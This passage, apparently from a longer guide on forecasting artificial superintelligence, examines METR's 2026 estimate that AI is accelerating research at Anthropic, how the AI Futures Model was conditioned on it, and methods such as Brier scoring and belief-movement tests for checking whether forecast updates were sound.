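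Their main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain this. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

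Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

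The published evidence is less secure than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different argument. Rodriguez reports Ord's point in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores are only the unredacted part of Anthropic's case. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

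Much of the November update depends on who is right here. If progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4 and AI caused 80% of that, the speedup due to AI would be a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so the finding would hardly have been a surprise. Readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of it.

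The scores may also overstate how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on the messy tasks that companies give it. He says the length of real tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations predict. He used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so the two findings could both be right.

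### Conditioning the model on the new figure

Lifland and colleagues published their response on 10 November. They first converted METR's estimates into the speed-up caused by AI alone, which they put at 1.7 times. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) In August they had judged that the real world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but a speed-up of 1.7 in November would be five months ahead of the scenario.

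They then checked how surprising the figure was. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which had the earliest dates, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%.

Next they *conditioned* the model on the figure. The model simulates many futures, each with different values for the unknown quantities. They kept only the futures in which the speed-up in November matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast became later.

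Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the forecast for SAR later, even though that speed-up is itself a sign that AI was helping. The typical future with a speed-up of 1.7 in November climbed more steeply, from less than 1.2 in May. The requirement therefore removes many of the steepest futures, the ones in which SAR comes soonest.

An invented set of 1,000 simulated futures shows the effect:

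| Kind of future | Number | Match the May figure | Match the November figure | Match both | SAR in 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little speed-up | 900 | 90 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Steady climb | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | No |
| Sudden climb | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 | Yes |

Before any evidence, the chance of SAR in 2027 is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The May figure alone raises it to 10 in 140, or 7%, and the November figure alone raises it to 60 in 100, or 60%. Together, the two figures raise it to 10 in 50, or 20%.

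A forecaster who adjusts her estimate separately for each figure cannot get this answer. Taken alone, the May figure has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the November figure has one of 23.5. Multiplying the odds by both gives a probability of 64%, higher than either figure gives by itself. The mistake is to use the May ratio as if the November figure were unknown. Among the futures that match the November figure, the May figure appears in 10 of the 60 sudden climbs and all 40 steady ones, so its ratio there is 1/6. A model applies the right ratio automatically because it counts only the futures that fit all the evidence.

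The February date is reliable only if the model is, however. The model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened, so it may be wrong, and filtering its simulations can't correct that. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, her confidence in the model should fall to about 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and reached no strong conclusions. They forecast overall that SAR would probably come at some point in 2027, but didn't commit to February.

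### How independent are the extrapolations?

The November update includes several other estimates of when SAR will arrive. One extrapolates *research taste*, the skill of choosing which ideas are worth testing.

| Method | SAR | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Anthropic's recent pace of progress |
| Labour uplift, exponential | Mid-2028 | Staff's own reports |
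| Share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 | Anthropic's own classification of its work |
| Uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 | ECI scores and, for December, staff's own reports |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | The assumption that better software alone can sustain an acceleration |
| AI Futures Model, conditioned on November | February 2027 | METR's estimate and the model's earlier assumptions |

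Most of the dates fall within about a year of each other, but they are based largely on one company over one year. METR's estimate draws on Anthropic's benchmark scores and staff reports, which also appear in other rows. If something unusual, such as catching up with rivals, made Anthropic's progress over the past year look faster than it was, most of the dates would be too early. By the formula for overlapping findings, six estimates that share half of their error carry less information than two independent ones.

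The same caution applies to August, when the three anchors gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift parameters. They acknowledged they might have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed.

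Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers another apparent confirmation. She points out that AI must be speeding up researchers much more than overall progress, because researchers improve only the software, while training computation grows at its own pace. To double overall progress, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, AI has to speed up researchers' work by the square of the software speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty about the doubling. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so she suggests a factor of about 10.

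Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. METR had already considered those staff reports when it reached its estimate, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Cotra's figure also rests on simple assumptions about how labour and experiments combine, and she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

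### Routes that do not need automated research

METR's report provides almost no information about how ASI might arrive without automated AI research. METR staff examined one company's work on present methods. They looked for shortages of computation, data and ideas that would stop the acceleration within a year, and found none that seemed significant, though their view changed several times. Their findings don't bear on whether a human researcher working alone will find a better method, or on how fast anyone can scan a brain.

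The report can still change the probability of a new method, because automated researchers might be the ones to find it. The invented forecaster could get her original figures for paths A (present methods scaled up), B (a new kind of method) and C (any other route) by giving AI a 40% chance of taking over most AI research by 2031:

| | A | B | C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most research | 70% | 35% | 10% | 82% |
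| It does not | 20% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Average, with a 40% chance of takeover | 40% | 20% | 10% | 54% |
| Average, with a 70% chance of takeover | 55% | 27.5% | 10% | 68% |

If METR's report persuades her to raise the 40% to 70%, the total rises from 54% to 68%. The chance without A, r, also rises, from 23.5% to 29.5%, so she would be wrong to treat the report as evidence about A alone. The 35% for futures without automated research does not change. She needs other evidence for that row, and it would matter most if the acceleration at Anthropic turned out to be temporary.

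### Should the team have moved sooner?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought the November updates were in the right direction but late. Many looked to him like corrections of an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He also thought some people were now going too far, and put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

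Someone who had expected a doubling had little reason to change her forecast when METR reported one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz lists signs that were already public, including Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, where the company had estimated six weeks earlier a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

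The best reply is that the earlier evidence was largely what Anthropic's staff said about themselves, and outsiders had good reasons to discount that. The developer trial had shown that programmers can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic staff survey and found it weak evidence because of its sample size, question framing, and other problems. The same month, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

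Cotra's reasoning shows how much depended on believing the staff. If software supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, her assumptions give roughly

overall speed-up = 1 + software's share × (√labour uplift − 1)

before any allowance for improvements getting harder to find.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Overall speed-up it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate, cited in August | 1.15 to 1.2 |
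| More than 2 | Thomas Kwa of METR, July | At least 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 12 | Informal reports from staff, autumn | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Kwa (2026) derived his figure from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he was right, an uplift just above 2 could mean only a modest overall speed-up. Only the staff's own figures suggested an overall speed-up close to 1.7.

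Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had addressed those figures in April. It called a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely, but said that believing in such a speed-up would radically shorten the forecast. Someone who holds that position should revise their forecast substantially, and at once, if independent investigators then report that the speed-up is real.

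The reply works less well for the autumn. The documentation for Opus 5.5 appeared after the team's August forecasts, but the team did not publish a new forecast until METR's report came out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Outsiders could not have known this, because Anthropic said in its August report only that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers.

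The figure of less than 4% is also hard to defend by citing doubts about the surveys. If a forecaster in August had given the staff reports only a 20% chance of being roughly right, and a speed-up of 1.7 by November a 50% chance if they were, the overall probability of that speed-up would have been at least 10%.

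## Checking whether the updates were sound

The forecaster will have only one outcome to check her main forecast against, and she may wait until the end of 2035 for it. Her 57% will look better than a rival's 30% if ASI arrives by then and worse if it doesn't, but neither outcome will prove who reasoned better from the evidence available in 2026. She also needs to find her mistakes early enough to correct them.

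The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested predictions by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a fully satisfactory test when the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also forecasts smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives, because people can observe these and may learn about the larger risks from them. Someone estimating the probability of ASI can likewise score her forecasts of smaller events along each path.

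### Short-run questions

She might start with questions like these:

| What it tests | Question |
|---|---|
| Path A, present methods scaled up | Will the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by at least 12 points in 2027? |
| Path B, a new kind of method | Will a system that is not a transformer match the leading language models on a broad set of tests by the end of 2028? |
| Path C, any other route | Will a team of AI agents do clearly better research than a single agent with the same computation by the end of 2028? |
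| The chance without A (r) | If a leading company's next large training run disappoints, will that company announce a major project on another method within a year? |

A common way to score the answers is the *Brier score*. In one version, it is twice the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. You can learn little about a forecaster from a handful of questions. Even if the events are independent, someone whose 70% forecasts are exactly right in the long run will see five or fewer of ten such events happen about 15% of the time.

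The question about r counts only if the training run disappoints. Skill at ordinary questions also may not carry over to conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. If people have the same weakness, a good record on the first three questions is weak evidence that her r is sound.

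### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Epoch AI compared the forecasts of 421 people with what happened in 2025, in a review written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
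| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
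| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were much worse on revenue. Part of that error came from the starting figure, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Starting from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

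While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. The later respondents were more accurate but overreacted slightly.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The hundreds of ranges all covered the same seven outcomes, so this is a small test.

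Forecasters can sometimes detect overconfidence before a question resolves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on AI questions for 2027. For a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of people, including himself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

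| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task done with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by the spring |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
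| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September, though nobody has formally validated the result. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in the autumn. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since cut that proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to 76,000.

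Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. A reader commenting on the forum post *2025 in AI predictions* judged that he was probably wrong, but that the true share may have been high.

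Epoch AI's respondents did better on benchmarks than the people Todd scored, perhaps because so many of them already expected rapid progress. Todd's period also includes most of 2026. The misses he recorded are not independent, because a general acceleration would raise scores in mathematics and programming together. Forecasters have not always underestimated progress, either. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting *faster* progress.

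Scoring forecasts is most useful when it helps the forecaster find the cause of an error. Todd found two causes for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, but on the scale where progress was steady, it matched a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his later forecasts were more accurate.

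However, scoring a forecast on a single deadline can be misleading. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave one of OpenAI's o-series models a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, for a poor Brier score of 0.72. Someone who expected the first solution in 2054 would have scored almost perfectly on the same question, although McLau was much nearer the truth. Asking about the same event for 2025, 2027 and 2030 would have shown that he was nearer.

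### From benchmark scores to ASI dates

Epoch AI's survey gives little support for the conclusion that people who expect ASI soon have been proved right. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the five tests than those who expected it sooner (averages of 0.059 and −0.014), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39).

Epoch AI also points out that someone with a long timeline may still expect high benchmark scores but think they are weak evidence of how close AI is to doing everything people can do. This is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both predict the same score and are right, neither has a reason to move towards the other's view.

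RE-Bench problems give quick, clear feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Naam argues that AI does much worse in real work than on tests, partly because the tests favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong. The revenue figures, however, suggest that AI is useful in real work, since customers presumably pay for that and not for test scores.

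Poor scores on questions about A give the forecaster a reason to distrust her estimate of A, especially if she got it by extending the same trends. But her evidence log may already include the unexpectedly good models. If so, the fact that forecasters underestimated them is the same evidence again, and she should use it to correct how she makes the next forecast, not to raise A a second time. She can also learn very little about B and C from the scores, because almost all of these questions concern present methods.

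### Too much movement

A forecaster can also test the series of probabilities itself, before anything resolves. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure how much a person changes her mind by adding up the squares of the changes. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly,

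expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes two lines. Let p be the probability now and q the next one. Then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A sound forecaster can't expect q to be higher or lower than p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero, both for a single step and when summed over several.

For example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0%, a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

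Now suppose the invented forecaster's total over two years went 57%, 30%, 60%, 35%, 65%. The movement is

0.27² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.315

and the fall in uncertainty is

0.57 × 0.43 − 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.018

She has changed her mind a lot but is hardly more certain than when she began. Augenblick and Rabin show that this pattern can come from overreacting to each new signal or from giving too little weight to earlier beliefs. Recording only the current probability makes the second error more likely, because it leaves out the earlier evidence.

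This one series is only a reason for suspicion, because the rule concerns averages. In the coin example, a perfectly rational person has a movement of 0.3125 half the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, starting from 50%, the chance of movement exceeding about 2.07 before the question resolves is at most 5%. Their numerical work suggests the true limit is nearer 1.31. The forecaster's swings add about 0.08 each on average, so she would need about 17 of them to reach even the lower figure.

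A better test pools many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when the movements add up to at least 3, which would take about 38 swings like hers. The short-run questions help her reach that total, since she updates those too.

Augenblick and Rabin's data covered nearly 300 geopolitical events and more than 3,000 forecasters. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Estimates from an algorithm that calculates baseball teams' chances of winning during a game moved slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and gain in certainty were nearly equal once they had removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

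The test misses some serious mistakes. In the section on adding up evidence, a forecaster who wrongly applied A's likelihood ratio to her total went from 56.8% to 30.5%, 12.7% and 4.6%. Her movement was 0.107, less than the 0.201 fall in her uncertainty, so it doesn't look excessive, even though her final figure is about 25 points too low. Too little movement in a single series also proves nothing, because a sound forecast can fall to zero in many small steps if ASI doesn't arrive.

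The test also doesn't work on a series of median dates, such as those of the AI Futures Project. Large swings are rare for a careful forecaster because probabilities have to stay between 0% and 100%, but dates have no such limit. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of *expected values*, however erratic, could be quite normal for a rational person, and the same problem affects medians. A team that wants others to be able to run this test should also publish its probability for a fixed year. Applying Carlsmith's limits on how often a probability should double requires the same kind of data.

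The average can also hide two opposite errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. The forecaster can check her log for this by reviewing entries with ratios near 1 separately from those with ratios far from 1.

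### Are small, frequent updates better?

Good forecasters tend to update often and in small steps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Participants could change their probabilities whenever they liked on the tournament's 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. The researchers repeatedly split each person's questions into two random halves and used updating habits in one half to predict accuracy in the other, to avoid measuring both on the same questions.

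The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved 20 percentage points at each change. The researchers divided people at the median on both habits:

| Size and frequency of updates | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

People who often re-entered the same number, confirming their forecast instead of changing it, did slightly worse than others with similar habits.

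Making smaller updates doesn't necessarily improve a person's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everybody's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller, and accuracy got worse by up to 4%. Changes 20% to 30% larger would have improved it by 0.3%. The people who updated in small steps had mostly made better forecasts to begin with, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started no better than others but finished better, and they also followed more news.

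About half the participants were randomly assigned to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources and updating. The training did not include advice to make small changes, yet the trained participants' changes to their forecasts were 12% smaller than the other participants', and their forecasts were more accurate. The smaller changes account for an estimated 29% of the improvement in accuracy.

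The finding may carry over only partly to ASI. A question with a nine-year deadline gives a forecaster far more time to collect evidence, but no outcomes to learn from along the way. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that the pattern may not hold where information comes in a few large pieces, as in clinical drug trials. Results from the largest AI training runs may arrive that way too. A forecaster used to moving two points at a time would update too little if every leading company stalled.

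Augenblick and Rabin's result gives a better guide to the size of her steps. If she starts at 57%, the squares of her changes should add up to 0.245 on average by the time the question resolves. Spread evenly over the 108 months to the end of 2035, that is a typical change of just under 5 points a month. Her drop from 56.8% to 41.1% after the disappointing training runs accounts for about a tenth of the 0.245. A few changes that large would be reasonable, but one every quarter would be too many.

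### Checking the structure

A reader can check the arithmetic connecting the paths to the total without waiting for any outcome. The total must equal a + (1 − a) × r, as before, and lie between the largest path probability and the sum of all the path probabilities.

The total probability can't be lower than r either. Suppose a commentator puts ASI by 2035 at 25%, but says elsewhere that there would still be a 35% chance if scaling failed. These can't both be right, because the possibility that scaling succeeds can only raise the total above 35%. Before calling this a mistake, the reader should check that he means "if scaling turns out to have failed" rather than "if governments banned scaling". A ban might send so much effort to other methods that their chance of producing ASI rose above his present total.

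The next step is to vary r, usually the least certain number in the estimate. After the disappointing training runs, the forecaster had A at 18.2%, r at 28% and a total of 41.1%. Changing r by 10 points either way gives this:

| r | Total before the news | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 50.8% | 32.9% | 17.9 points |
| 28% | 56.8% | 41.1% | 15.7 points |
| 38% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 13.5 points |

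Her claim that the news lowered the chance of ASI by more than 10 points still holds. Her estimate that the chance is now about 40% depends on r, so she should publish it with a range.

Somebody else should also classify the evidence. The forecaster gives a colleague the log with the paths, ratios and totals removed, and asks him to fill in the paths and ratios. He must not know her total, or he may choose ratios that lead to it. In the sample log for 2027, a small model of a new kind learned from far less data, and she gave this a ratio of 1.5 for path B. If he treats the model as an improvement to present methods and gives the 1.5 to path A instead, A rises from 12.6% to 17.7% and B falls from 24.8% to 18.0%, but the total falls only from 40.1% to 38.6%.

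Such a disagreement can seem harmless until more news arrives. If another large training run disappoints, again with a ratio of 1/3 for A, her total falls to 34.7% and his to 30.3%. They should settle the boundary between A and B before that happens. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that the classification is right, because two people who read the same newsletters may make the same mistake.

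### A checklist for someone else's forecast

Most published forecasts come without a log, so a reader has to work with the probabilities and reasons the forecaster gives.

1. Check that the event, the deadline and the assumption about a deliberate slowdown stay the same from one update to the next. Set aside any change that comes from a new definition.
2. Find the probability of each path. If the forecaster gives none, look for what she expects to happen if her favoured path fails, which is her r.
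3. Recalculate the total. If it is below r or the largest path probability, or above the sum of the paths, the forecast is wrong whatever happens later.
4. Move r up and down by 10 points and see which of her conclusions survive.
5. Compare the fall in the total with the fall in the path. After bad news about one path alone, the total should fall by fewer points.
6. Trace her reasons to their sources, and count reasons that could all be wrong for the same cause as little more than one.
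7. If she has published probabilities for many questions, compare the squared changes with the fall in uncertainty. Don't draw conclusions from one short series.
8. Look up how her short-run forecasts turned out, and whether they concern the path that supplies most of her total.
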